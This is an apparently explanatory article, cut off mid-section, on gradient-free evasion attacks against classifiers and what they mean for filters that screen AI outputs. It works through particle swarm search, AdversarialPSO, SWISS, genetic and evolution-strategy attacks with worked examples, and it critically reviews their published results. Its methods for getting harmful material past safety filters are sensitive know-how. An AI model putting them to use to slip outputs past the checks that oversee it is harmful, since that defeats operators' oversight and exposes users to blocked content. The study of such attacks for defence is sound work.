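# Gradient-free evasion attacks on classifiers and the threat they pose to AI output filters

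## What an evasion attack is and what an output filter does

An evasion attack changes an input so that an already trained classifier misjudges it. Spammers carried out early evasion attacks by padding their messages with innocent words until mail filters let them through. Many companies that offer AI systems now run an output filter, a classifier that screens what the system produces and blocks what it judges harmful. Anyone who wants the blocked material has a motive to evade the filter. Gradient-free attacks work without the classifier's internal numbers, which some other evasion attacks require. The attacker submits many candidate inputs, keeps those that get the most promising answers, and submits variations of them.

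A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an email or a picture, and returns a label from a fixed list. Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) writes the score of an input x as g(x). The label is "legitimate" if g(x) is below zero and "malicious" otherwise. A neural network with many classes returns a score between 0 and 1 for each class. The scores add up to 1, and the label is the class with the highest score. People usually read these scores as the classifier's confidence, but labels with a score of 0.9 are not necessarily right nine times in ten.

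An adversarial example is a changed input that fools the classifier. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. This distinction disappears for a filter with only two labels. The definition also assumes that the true label has stayed the same. A spammer who rewrites an advertisement into a sincere letter to a friend has not evaded the filter, because the message is no longer spam. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, notes that evaluations of such attacks assume an unchanged true label. That assumption is safe for faint changes to pixels but much less safe for reworded text.

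Poisoning is a different attack that happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself so that the classifier learns the wrong thing. An evader leaves the classifier unchanged and alters the input. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), only backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the input. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input to get it past the classifier.

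### The gradient, and attackers who lack it

Take a picture of four grey pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a toy classifier with this score:

score = 2 × p₁ − 1 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ − 2 × p₄ + 0.3

The picture (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8) has a score of 0.1, which is above the threshold of zero, so the classifier flags it. The gradient lists how fast the score would rise for each pixel if that pixel grew slightly brighter while the others stayed the same. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines it in the same way, as the local rate of change of the output for each input with the other inputs fixed. Here the gradient is the list of weights, (2, −1, 3, −2).

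An attacker who knows the weights can tell which way to change each pixel to lower the score. Darkening pixels 1 and 3 by 0.05 and brightening pixels 2 and 4 by 0.05 lowers it by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.4, to −0.3, so the picture passes.

Four pixels make the trick look modest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out what happens with n of them. If the weights have an average size of m and the attacker moves each pixel by ε in the right direction, the score moves by ε × m × n. No pixel has changed by more than ε, yet the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, and a photograph has tens of thousands. Neural networks are not linear like the toy, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same recipe to work. They tested it with one step along the sign of the gradient:

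η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the loss that training reduces, ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the input, and η is the change to the picture. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the changed pictures wrong and a deeper network 89.4%. On a photograph, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label. The change is effective because of its direction, which comes from the gradient. Random noise of the same size does far less because its effects on the score tend to cancel out.

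Someone who has the model's weights can compute the gradient by backpropagation. This method starts at the score and works back through the network's layers, using each layer's weights to multiply rates of change, and one pass gives the rate for every pixel. An attacker with only query access can send inputs and see the answers but can't see the weights, and so can't run this calculation.

The attacker can approximate the slope by nudging one pixel, sending the picture, noting how far the score moved, and repeating this for every other pixel. One step takes four extra queries for the toy picture and 150,528 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Suya and colleagues class such methods as gradient-estimation attacks, and much of the later work on them tries to get a usable slope from fewer queries. Gradient-free attacks don't estimate the slope. They only check whether one candidate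 did better than another, so they also work on classifiers that have no useful gradient, such as a decision tree whose output jumps from one value to the next. One example is particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidates moves towards the best points that each of them and the whole group have found.

### What the attacker gets back

How well any of these searches can work depends on what the classifier returns for each query. With score access, the attacker sees the classifier's numerical confidence. Suya and colleagues distinguish services that return scores for all classes from those that return only the top few. This difference matters for a classifier that recognises a thousand kinds of object, but not for a filter with two labels whose scores add up to 1, because the attacker can calculate one score from the other.

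With label access, the attacker sees only the decision, such as blocked or not blocked. In the toy example, darkening pixel 3 by 0.02 lowers the score from 0.10 to 0.04, more than halfway to the threshold. An attacker with score access would keep the change, but one with label access still sees "flagged" and learns almost nothing. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) states that neither gradient-based nor score-based methods work when only the predicted label is available. That is true of those methods as they stand, but Suya and colleagues list several attacks that estimate a gradient from labels alone. These attacks start from an input that is already on the wrong side of the threshold and search along the boundary, where small changes do flip the label.

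Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argued that the main concern is an attacker who sees only a classifier's labels, since deployed systems rarely reveal their scores. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, report that Azure's API and GPT-4, for example, did not return the probability scores developers need to compute certain standard measures of accuracy. An attacker using those services would lack the scores too.

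Evasion is hardest when the attacker can't query the target at all. Someone who writes malware for a particular victim, for example, may have no chance to test it on the victim's scanner first. The attacker then has to use a surrogate model, a classifier that they hold and can attack as often as they like, and hope it is similar enough to the target for the attack to work there too. Biggio and colleagues trained such surrogates on data of the same kind as the target's training data. They added that an attacker who can get labels from the target should train the surrogate on those, so in practice attackers often use both surrogates and queries.

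The number of queries an attacker can make ranges from none to unlimited. A provider may cap requests or charge for each one, and an attacker may send fewer to avoid suspicion. At the unlimited end, Suya and colleagues describe a model that runs on the attacker's hardware inside an encrypted enclave, where its weights stay hidden but nobody counts the queries.

### How large a change is

Without a limit on the change, evasion would be trivial, since the attacker could swap the whole picture for a different one. Researchers therefore allow only inputs within a fixed distance of the original. Biggio and colleagues write the attacker's problem as finding the input x within distance d_max of the original x⁰ that has the lowest score g(x). The inputs within that distance form the search space.

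Two distances dominate work on images, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give both for pixels on the 0-to-1 scale:

- largest change to any coordinate (written L∞): max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|
- Euclidean distance (written L₂): √Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The attack on the four-pixel picture moved every pixel by 0.05, so its largest change is 0.05 and its Euclidean distance is √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.1. The attacker could instead have darkened only pixel 3, by 0.1. That lowers the score by 0.3, to −0.2, so this picture also passes. The Euclidean distance is again 0.1, but the largest change has doubled. A rule that no pixel may move by more than 0.05 would therefore allow the first attack but not the second. Another measure in use, L₀, counts the altered pixels. By that measure the second attack is the smaller change, because it alters one pixel and the first alters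 four.

There is no general answer to which distance is right. Carlini and Wagner say that none of them matches human perception perfectly, and they leave the search for a better one to others. Outside images, the limits are different. Biggio and colleagues suggest that a spammer's limit might be the number of words that can change before the message loses its point. In their tests on malicious PDF files, an attacker could add content but not remove it. Every such limit approximates what matters, which is whether people would still give the changed input its original label.

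### From spam to language models

Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, but its practical history starts with spam. In January 2004 John Graham-Cumming showed how to use one learning spam filter to find words that, when added to a message, would get it past another. In the same year Dalvi and colleagues showed how to defeat linear spam filters, which add up a weight for each word. Lowd and Meek did related work, which Vassilev and colleagues date to 2004 and Brendel and colleagues to 2005. Many researchers' hope that more complicated classifiers would hold up better faded around 2013, when Biggio's group and, independently, Szegedy and colleagues used gradients to fool neural networks. In 2017 Brendel and colleagues fooled large image classifiers using only the labels they returned, and also tried the attack on two commercial classifiers from the company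 Clarifai. Researchers later adapted searches they had built for text classifiers to look for inputs that bring out a particular behaviour in a chatbot, and the classifiers that guard chatbots became targets too.

Nearly all of this happened in research settings, and attackers with something to gain have often succeeded with simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case, reported by Apruzzese and colleagues, involving a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

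### Where a filter sits and how it errs

A classifier can screen the request sent to an AI system or the output the system produces. A filter on the request can stop the exchange before the system has produced anything, but the attacker writes the request and so directly controls the classifier's input. An output filter reads what the system wrote, which the attacker can influence only through the system. An operator can also give one classifier both the request and the output. This helps when the output is ambiguous by itself. For example, "Yes, that should be safe" may be good or terrible advice, depending on the question.

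According to François and colleagues, most closed models available through an API have some built-in safety mechanisms, such as input and output filters. The classifier in such a filter is often a language model with its own instructions or extra training for the task. Vassilev and colleagues consider these filters useful as one layer of defence among several, but caution that attackers can target the filters too. They add that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors, in which case it provides less extra protection than it seems to.

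Even without an attacker, a filter makes two kinds of error. It can let a harmful output through (missed harm) or block a harmless one (a false alarm). Suppose a filter scores ten outputs for harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Four are harmful, with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. Six are harmless, with scores of 0.65, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. The filter blocks every output that scores at or above a threshold.

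| Threshold | Missed harm (of 4) | False alarms (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful outputs but also more harmless ones. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error here, because one harmless output scores higher than two of the harmful ones, and only a better classifier could fix that. The standard way to show this tradeoff is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of harmful items caught against the share of harmless items blocked at every possible threshold.

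The operator can lower the threshold less than the table suggests, because most traffic is harmless. Suppose that one output in a thousand is harmful and the filter blocks only 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, it will then block 999 harmless ones and at most 100 harmful ones.

An evasion attack lowers a harmful output's score on this same scale so that the filter misses an item it would have caught. For this reason, Biggio and colleagues hold that ordinary accuracy tests cannot establish how secure a classifier is. They also warn that an attack that only just crosses the threshold is easy to undo. If an attacker lowers the score of the 0.9 output to 0.48, just under a threshold of 0.5, the operator can catch it by moving the threshold to 0.45, without adding any false alarms among the ten outputs above. If the attacker gets the score down to 0.08, a threshold low enough to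 catch it would also block five of the six harmless outputs.

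## How a particle swarm searches for a misclassified input

Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) searches a space for a good point by moving a group of candidates, called particles, through it. James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced it in 1995 as a model of how flocks of birds forage for food. In an evasion attack, each particle is a changed version of the input, and the attacker sends it to the classifier to learn its fitness, a number that measures how good the candidate is.

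### The update rule

Each particle has a position x, which is the changed input itself, and a velocity v, which is the move it makes next. Both are lists with one number for every coordinate, such as the brightness of a pixel. The attacker also keeps a record of p, the best position this particle has had so far, and g, the best position any particle has had. Mosli, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *They Might Not Be Giants*, give the rule for one round as:

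new v = w × v + c₁ × r₁ × (g − x) + c₂ × r₂ × (p − x)

new x = x + new v

The first term, inertia, carries part of the particle's last move into the next one, and the weight w sets how much. A particle therefore keeps moving in the same direction for a while, even where no other particle has been. The second term pulls the particle towards the swarm's best position, g, and the third pulls it towards its own best. Both pulls grow with distance, so a particle far from g makes a larger jump than one close to it. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the pulls. r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn again in every round, so two runs from the same start can take different paths.

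After each move, the attacker sends the new position to the classifier. If the position's fitness is better than the particle's previous best, it becomes the new p, and if it is better than the swarm's previous best, it also becomes the new g. Each round uses one query per particle.

### Three particles and two features

Suppose an attacker can change two features of an input by amounts a and b, each between −1 and 1, and the classifier computes

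score = sigmoid(2.5 − 2a − b)

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The classifier flags an input that scores 0.5 or more. The unchanged input, at (0, 0), scores 0.924, and the fitness of a candidate is how far its score has dropped below that.

Three particles start at (0.2, 0), (0, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.1) with zero velocity. The inertia weight is 0.5 and both pull weights are 2. To keep the arithmetic repeatable, both random factors stay at 0.75, so each pull is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 times the distance to its target.

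Particle 3 has the lowest score at the start, 0.802, so its position is the swarm's best. Particle 1 has no velocity yet and is sitting on its own best position, which leaves only the pull towards particle 3. That pull is 1.5 × (0.3, 0.1) = (0.45, 0.15). The particle moves to (0.65, 0.15) and its score falls from 0.891 to 0.741. The other moves follow in the same way, with the swarm's best updated at the end of each round:

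| Round | Particle 1 | Score | Particle 2 | Score | Particle 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.200, 0.000) | 0.891 | (0.000, 0.600) | 0.870 | (0.500, 0.100) | 0.802 |
| 1 | (0.650, 0.150) | 0.741 | (0.750, −0.150) | 0.760 | (0.500, 0.100) | 0.802 |
| 2 | (0.875, 0.225) | 0.628 | (0.975, −0.075) | 0.651 | (0.725, 0.175) | 0.706 |
| 3 | (0.988, 0.263) | 0.565 | (0.938, 0.413) | 0.553 | (1.000, 0.288) | 0.553 |
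| 4 | (0.969, 0.506) | 0.514 | (0.919, 0.656) | 0.502 | (1.000, 0.531) | 0.492 |

The swarm crosses the threshold in the fourth round, when particle 3 reaches 0.492 on the fifteenth query, counting the three starting positions. In the third round, the rule would have moved particle 3 to a = 1.0625, but the limit holds it at 1. That round ends in an exact tie between particles 2 and 3. The table keeps particle 2 as the swarm's best because the attacker scored it first. If the tie had gone to particle 3, the swarm would have crossed the threshold one round later.

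Fifteen queries is a decent result for such a small swarm. The points that pass fill a triangle in one corner of the square. The triangle has an area of 1/16 and the square has an area of 4, so random guessing would take 64 queries on average. The starting points were somewhat lucky, though, because none of them lay on the wrong side of the original.

### Why a swarm can stall

In the second round of the example, particle 1 was already at both its own best point and the swarm's, so both pulls on it were zero. Inertia alone moved it, repeating half of its previous move, to a point better than any the swarm had tried.

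If the inertia weight is set to zero and everything else stays the same, the search fails. The swarm's best score falls from 0.802 to 0.741, 0.706 and 0.687, dropping by less each time. After every two rounds, the three particles form the same triangle at a quarter of its previous size. They converge on (0.8, 0.2), where the score is 0.668, so the best score never reaches 0.5.

This is premature convergence, and the example shows that it can happen even with a simple classifier. The score slopes straight down towards the corner (1, 1), with no dip on the way where a search could get stuck. The swarm stalls because both pulls depend on distances between positions the particles have already visited. When the particles come together, those distances shrink to zero and the particles stop moving. A real classifier's score is usually less regular, so the particles may also gather around a point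 that is better than everything near it but still on the wrong side of the threshold.

Much of the later work on PSO concerns how fast the particles should settle. Shi and Eberhart found that the search worked better if inertia fell steadily over the run:

w = w_end + (w_start − w_end) × (1 − t / t_max)

Here t is the current round and t_max is the last one. For instance, if w falls from 0.9 to 0.4 over 100 rounds, it is 0.65 after 50. The particles make long moves early on, when they have tested few points, and shorter moves later around the best points they have found.

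Clerc and Kennedy proposed a constriction factor k, which multiplies the whole velocity, including the pulls:

new v = k × [v + c₁ × r₁ × (g − x) + c₂ × r₂ × (p − x)]

Mosli and colleagues describe the constriction factor as a way to avoid premature convergence. It shortens every move, which stops particles from overshooting the best points by more and more. But a factor that is too small would make the swarm settle early, as zero inertia did above. Some versions use both devices, either together throughout the run or with the constriction factor only in the second half, in which case a search that succeeds in the first half never uses it.

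PSO tends to find good points quickly and the best point slowly, if at all. An attacker can tolerate more premature convergence than an engineer who wants the best possible design, because the attacker only needs a point across the threshold.

### AdversarialPSO, step by step

Mosli and colleagues turned this search into an attack on image classifiers and called it AdversarialPSO. Its fitness function for a changed image x′ is

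fitness = |p₀ − p₁| − (c / n) × ‖x − x′‖₂

where p₀ is the classifier's confidence in its original label before the change and p₁ its confidence in the same label afterwards. The second part is a penalty on the Euclidean distance between the two images, with a weight c. Suppose the confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.40 and the distance is 1.4. With c = 1, the fitness is 0.55 minus 1.4/n. If n is the number of coordinates, as in an ordinary mean, it is 3,072 for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, and the penalty is less than 0.0005. It could then decide between two nearly equal candidates but would hardly steer the search.

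The formula's absolute value also rewards a rise in the classifier's confidence as much as a fall, although the surrounding text makes clear that an untargeted attack is meant to lower it. This matters little when the confidence starts near its maximum, because it then has almost no room to rise.

The attack creates its initial particles by copying the original image and changing a random subset of the coordinates in each copy. A setting called the change rate fixes how many coordinates change. A high rate spreads the particles widely but also puts them far from the original, so the changes are more visible.

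AdversarialPSO then moves the particles, but unlike the standard rule, it uses only the sign of each velocity component to decide whether that coordinate goes up or down. The length of the move is a fixed step size times a random number between 0 and 1. In the two-feature example, particle 1's first velocity was (0.45, 0.15), so under this rule both features would go up by the same small amount. The attack also keeps every coordinate within a limit B of its original value and within the valid brightness range.

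Three small additions help the search. In each round, the attack returns one particle to the original image and moves it one step towards the swarm's best position, in case that is enough to cause a misclassification. It also tests the centre of the swarm, which tends to be closer to the original than most particles are. These two additions each use one extra query per round. Finally, with a low probability, the attack randomly changes some of a particle's coordinates, a technique borrowed from genetic algorithms.

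Only the random push can bring a coordinate into the search if no particle has changed it yet. At such a coordinate, x, p and g are equal and the velocity is zero, so the update rule alone will never change it. If ten particles each start with their own random 5% of coordinates changed, about 60% of coordinates (0.95¹⁰) begin in this state.

Once the classifier mislabels a particle, the attack tries to shrink the change by repeatedly halving the difference between the changed image and the original. When the correct label comes back, it undoes the last halving. These checks also use queries, but they let the attacker search with larger steps and reduce the change afterwards.

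### The reported results

Mosli and colleagues tested the attack on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs). They used the first 1,000 correctly classified test images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, and 150 from ImageNet. They compared the attack with *ZOO* (2017), a gradient-estimation attack. The figures below are for untargeted attacks, and distance means Euclidean distance.

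| Images | AdversarialPSO: success | Mean queries | Mean distance | ZOO: success | Queries (calculated) | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 593 | 4.14 | 100% | 384,000 | 1.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.6% | 1,224 | 1.41 | 100% | 128,000 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet | 82.0% | 2,833 | 3.83 | 88.9% | 1,280,000 | 1.20 |

The attack needs very little computing power. On an ordinary laptop, it took about eight seconds for one CIFAR-10 image and about five minutes for one ImageNet photograph. It also worked on other kinds of classifier, with success rates of 97.8% and 100% on two further CIFAR-10 models and 100% and 94.7% on two further MNIST models. Targeted attacks succeeded less often, about 72% of the time on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and needed more queries, with means of 1,882 and 6,512 respectively.

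AdversarialPSO made larger changes than ZOO on all three collections. ZOO's changes were about a third as large on ImageNet and about a seventh as large on CIFAR-10. A distance of 4.14 on a digit is equivalent to turning about 17 of its 784 pixels from black to white. Mosli and colleagues judged validity, meaning whether people would still read the same digit, by looking at the pictures themselves. They found the changes unsuspicious when they saw a picture without the original next to it, but they report no test with other viewers.

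### How large the saving in queries is

In the table, the query figure for *ZOO* on ImageNet is about 450 times that for AdversarialPSO, but it is the query budget for a whole run, including any queries used to improve an image that was already misclassified. Mosli and colleagues did not count ZOO's queries. They multiplied the number of iterations in the original experiments by the number of evaluations per iteration. This is visible in their MNIST figures for ZOO, which are 384,000 for both targeted and untargeted attacks, although targeted attacks are harder.

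Another problem is that the ImageNet query count of 1,280,000 must belong to a different setting than the success rate next to it. *ZOO* limited the runs behind the 88.9% success rate and the distance of 1.20 to 1,500 iterations, and no whole number of evaluations per iteration gives 1,280,000 over that many iterations.

*AutoZOOM* (2018), which proposed a successor to ZOO that needs fewer queries, measured how many queries ZOO had made when it first succeeded. The mean was 271,628 on ImageNet, with a 94% success rate, and 3,958 on CIFAR-10, with 100%. By these counts, AdversarialPSO uses about 96 times fewer queries than ZOO on ImageNet but only about three times fewer on CIFAR-10, where the calculated figure gave more than a hundred. The comparison is still rough, since the two papers attacked different images and AdversarialPSO's reduction step adds queries after the first success. AdversarialPSO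 does save many queries on large photographs, but on small pictures the saving is modest and comes with much larger changes to the image.

Mosli and colleagues also compare AdversarialPSO with an attack that uses a surrogate model. The surrogate attack needed 4,650 queries to the target and fooled it on only 33% of MNIST images and 25% of CIFAR-10 images. AdversarialPSO had a higher success rate and a lower query count, but the query counts measure different things. The attacker makes the 4,650 queries once, to train the surrogate, and can then use it on any number of images. AdversarialPSO needs 1,224 queries for each CIFAR-10 image, so its total is higher after four images. The swarm is therefore the better choice for an attacker who wants one particular image misclassified, but one who has thousands of images and needs only a few to get through might do better with the surrogate.

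The fairest comparison in the paper is with GenAttack, which uses a genetic algorithm, because Mosli and colleagues ran its code themselves. AdversarialPSO needed a third as many queries on MNIST and ImageNet (2,833 against 8,590 on ImageNet) but only 10% fewer on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they stopped GenAttack at 5,000 steps, although its developers recommend up to 100,000, and it succeeded 75% of the time. With the longer limit it reached 100% with a mean of 11,081 queries, but its changes to the images were then twice as large as AdversarialPSO's. PSO is therefore the better choice when queries are limited, though it reduces them by a factor of about three at best.

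### Success rates without a fixed limit

AdversarialPSO initially limits the change to any coordinate to 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for MNIST, on a brightness scale with a range of 1. If five rounds pass without improvement, it doubles both its step size and this limit. It stops only after 20 rounds without improvement, so the limit can double more than once.

On CIFAR-10, doubling the limit once allows changes of 0.1, and doubling it again allows 0.2. On MNIST, the first doubling raises the limit to 1, which lets any pixel take any value. The 96.3% and 99.6% success rates therefore include images on which the attack exceeded its starting limit of 0.5 or 0.05, because it could double the limit as many times as it needed. Mosli and colleagues disclose this and say that only some images required it, but they don't give the share that did or the success rate without doubling.

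Another of their experiments gives an idea of how much it matters. They attacked 100 random CIFAR-10 images with the limit fixed, and with the doubling, the other additions and the reduction step all switched off. These results are for a change rate of 10%:

| Particles | Fixed limit | Success | Mean queries | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 63% | 215 | 2.57 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 90% | 912 | 2.42 |
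| 100 | 0.15 | 96% | 1,618 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 90% | 2,184 | 1.72 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 83% | 2,764 | 1.30 |

The main result, a 99.6% success rate, also came from swarms of ten particles. With a fixed limit three times as high as the one those swarms started from, ten particles succeeded only 63% of the time. The whole difference can't be attributed to the doubling, because the fixed-limit runs also lacked the random pushes and the two extra test points. Still, it would be badly misleading to read 99.6% as the share of CIFAR-10 images that a small swarm can flip with faint changes.

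A large swarm can succeed without a looser limit on changes to the input, but it needs more queries. Going from 10 to 100 particles raised the success rate by 33 percentage points and took seven and a half times as many queries. The large swarm needed fewer rounds, about 16 instead of 21, but each round used ten times as many queries. Halving the limit to 0.075 then lowered the success rate by 13 points and added about 1,100 queries. An attacker therefore has to trade off few queries, small changes and a high success rate against one another.

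A large swarm may help partly because it covers more of the picture. With random pushes switched off, pixels that no particle changes at the start stay unchanged throughout the search. At a change rate of 10%, that would be about 35% of coordinates for ten particles and almost none for a hundred. But coverage can't be the whole explanation, because success fell to 43% when ten particles started with every coordinate changed. Mosli and colleagues suspect that the distance penalty held those swarms back. That would require a much heavier penalty than the one that results if n is the number of coordinates.

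They also found that the swarm did better overall when the pull towards each particle's own best started strong and weakened during the run, while the pull towards the swarm's best grew. Particles then search separately for longer before they gather, which should help prevent the stalling described above. They proposed using several small swarms with different starting points, but did not test this.

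A revised version of AdversarialPSO appeared at a security conference in 2020. It divides the image into blocks and assigns each particle its own set, with new blocks every round, so pixels no longer drop out of the search at the start. It also reverses any move that lowered the fitness, and goes from coarse blocks to finer ones. Its success rates were 98.5% on MNIST, 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and 96.9% on ImageNet. The ImageNet rate is 15 points higher than the first version's, and the CIFAR-10 rate is almost five points lower. The first version reportedly needed substantially fewer queries than the best earlier attacks, while the revised one reportedly needs about as many as they did.

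### SWISS, BANA and another swarm

The same 2019 paper contains a second attack, SWISS (Swarms with Individual Search Spaces), which finds which parts of an image the classifier relies on. It cuts the list of coordinates into chunks and gives one to each particle. Each particle changes its whole chunk as far as the valid range allows, and the attacker checks whether the label flips. SWISS keeps the chunks that flip the label, restores the rest of the image, divides the kept coordinates among the particles and repeats the process. With two particles, this resembles a binary search. If the important pixels lie in different chunks, no single particle may be able to flip the label, so after five rounds without progress SWISS uses fewer particles with larger chunks.

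When SWISS can't narrow the region any further, it removes unnecessary changes. It first restores coordinates one at a time, keeping each restoration unless the correct label returns. Then it shrinks the remaining changes. Mosli and colleagues found that restoring first saved almost a third of the queries.

SWISS succeeded on 100% of MNIST images, 99.8% of CIFAR-10 images and 71% of ImageNet photographs, using an average of 3,043, 2,457 and 8,429 queries respectively. The first two rates are less impressive than they look because SWISS has no distance limit and can move every coordinate to the end of its range. Its changes were also larger than AdversarialPSO's, except on MNIST. Its targeted attacks succeeded only 19% of the time on MNIST and 32% on CIFAR-10, perhaps because pushing a region to its extremes can remove the evidence for one label without creating evidence for another.

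"Swarm" doesn't always mean PSO in this literature. *A Black-box Attack on Neural Networks Based on Swarm Evolutionary Algorithm* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019) presented an earlier attack, BANA, which is a genetic algorithm. It mixes the better candidates with one another and adds random noise, but the candidates have no velocity and aren't pulled towards a best position. Liu and colleagues left other swarm methods for future work.

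BANA minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the image's distance from the original, and the second is the classifier's remaining lead for the correct label, multiplied by a very large number. While the correct label is ahead, the second term dominates and the search tries to change the label. Once the label has flipped, the second term is zero and the search brings the image closer to the original. BANA therefore doesn't need a separate reduction step like AdversarialPSO's.

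The attack succeeded on all 900 images in its untargeted tests on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. For convolutional networks (the usual kind for images), the mean distance was 3.90 on MNIST and 0.82 on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues don't report query counts, but at one query per candidate, their settings imply 20,000 queries for a digit (100 candidates over 200 rounds) and 40,000 for a CIFAR-10 picture (200 candidates over 200 rounds). For ImageNet, they show a few examples but give no success rate.

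*Attacking Black-Box Image Classifiers with Particle Swarm Optimization* (2019) uses one PSO variant for targeted attacks and another for untargeted ones. It reports that the variants reduce both the number of queries and the dependence on feedback, with up to 96.0% success for targeted attacks. This is hard to compare with AdversarialPSO's 72%, which is a mean over 999 attempts rather than an "up to" figure.

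### Scores or labels

AdversarialPSO needs a target that returns confidences, because its fitness function uses two of them, p₀ and p₁. Mosli and colleagues state this assumption later in their paper, but their abstract describes an attacker who observes "the labels returned by the model", which would not be enough to run the attack. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.pso_attack*, an implementation of the attack for Huawei's AI software, also uses confidences in its fitness function.

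In the two-feature example, an attacker who could see only the labels would have received 14 identical answers before the swarm crossed the threshold. With no visible change in confidence, AdversarialPSO's fitness function would be left with only the distance penalty. The unchanged image would then have the best fitness, so the swarm would move back towards it.

Some parts of the attack need only the classifier's label. The reduction step checks only whether the wrong label remains, as does SWISS when it restores coordinates. Both start from an image that is already misclassified, so the attacker can make progress by reducing its distance to the original. *Improved Adversarial Attack against Black-box Machine Learning Models* also applies PSO to images that are already misclassified. Its attacker sees only the final label, and it combines PSO with an existing attack that searches along the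 decision boundary. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (2026) also relies only on the final label but uses a different evolutionary search, CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a probability distribution and adjusts the distribution after each round. On ImageNet, its attack ran more than three times as fast as any attack it was compared with.

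## Other gradient-free searches and the feedback each one needs

Particle swarm optimization is one of several searches that can find a misclassified image without the classifier's gradient. An attacker who can see the classifier's scores has the most methods to choose from. Some of these methods only compare candidates, while others use the scores to estimate the gradient. An attacker who sees only labels needs a different starting point, because most candidates get the same label. An attacker who can't query the target has to work on a surrogate model.

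### Comparing candidates by their scores

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of changed images and breeds new ones from it. Selection picks the parents, favouring those with high fitness. Crossover builds a child from some coordinates of one parent and the rest from the other. Mutation then changes a few of the child's coordinates at random. GenAttack works this way, and Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, note that it picks parents in proportion to their fitness.

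Crossover can combine two flagged candidates into one that passes, as the two-feature classifier from the previous section shows, with score = sigmoid(2.5 − 2a − b) and a threshold of 0.5. The classifier flags both (0.9, −0.2), which scores 0.711, and (0.1, 0.8), which scores 0.818. Fitness is the drop from the unchanged input's score of 0.924, so the candidates have fitness values of 0.213 and 0.106, and the first is twice as likely to become a parent. A child that takes a from the first candidate and b from the second is (0.9, 0.8), which scores 0.475 and passes. The opposite child, (0.1, −0.2), scores 0.924 and has a fitness of zero, so it won't be selected as a parent.

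Differential evolution makes a new candidate by taking three existing ones, u, v and w, and computing u + F × (v − w), where F is a fixed factor. The new candidate replaces an older one only if its fitness is better. The one-pixel attack uses this method to look for a single pixel whose change flips the label. Each candidate consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour.

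Zarzecki and Arabas compared seven optimisers on images, including four versions of differential evolution, and let each run test up to 500 candidates in each of 500 rounds. On CIFAR-10, an attack's success depended most on how far it was allowed to change each colour value. With a limit of 0.01, standard differential evolution fooled the classifier on 2.6% of images, always at the first query, before any evolution had taken place. With limits of 0.1 and 0.2, most of the methods fooled the classifier on the majority of images.

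Evolution strategies draw new candidates at random around their current best guess. The simplest, (1+1)-ES, keeps one candidate, adds random noise to it and accepts the result if the fitness improves. CMA-ES draws a group of candidates and learns which coordinates to change together. In *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) ran both against ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet, with at most 10,000 queries per image. At a perturbation limit of 0.01, CMA-ES succeeded on 83.5% of images and (1+1)-ES on 22.1%. At 0.09, the rates were 100% and 95.3%, and for half of the images the first or second random candidate was enough. A good search therefore helps most when the limit is tight. Qiu and colleagues suspect that CMA-ES explores better because it keeps 25 candidates instead of one, but the two methods also draw their candidates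 differently, so the test can't show which difference is responsible.

### Rebuilding a gradient from scores

ZOO, the attack that Mosli and colleagues compared with their swarm, nudges one coordinate at a time, a method called finite differences. It tests a small step h in both directions:

slope for coordinate i ≈ (F(x + h × eᵢ) − F(x − h × eᵢ)) / 2h

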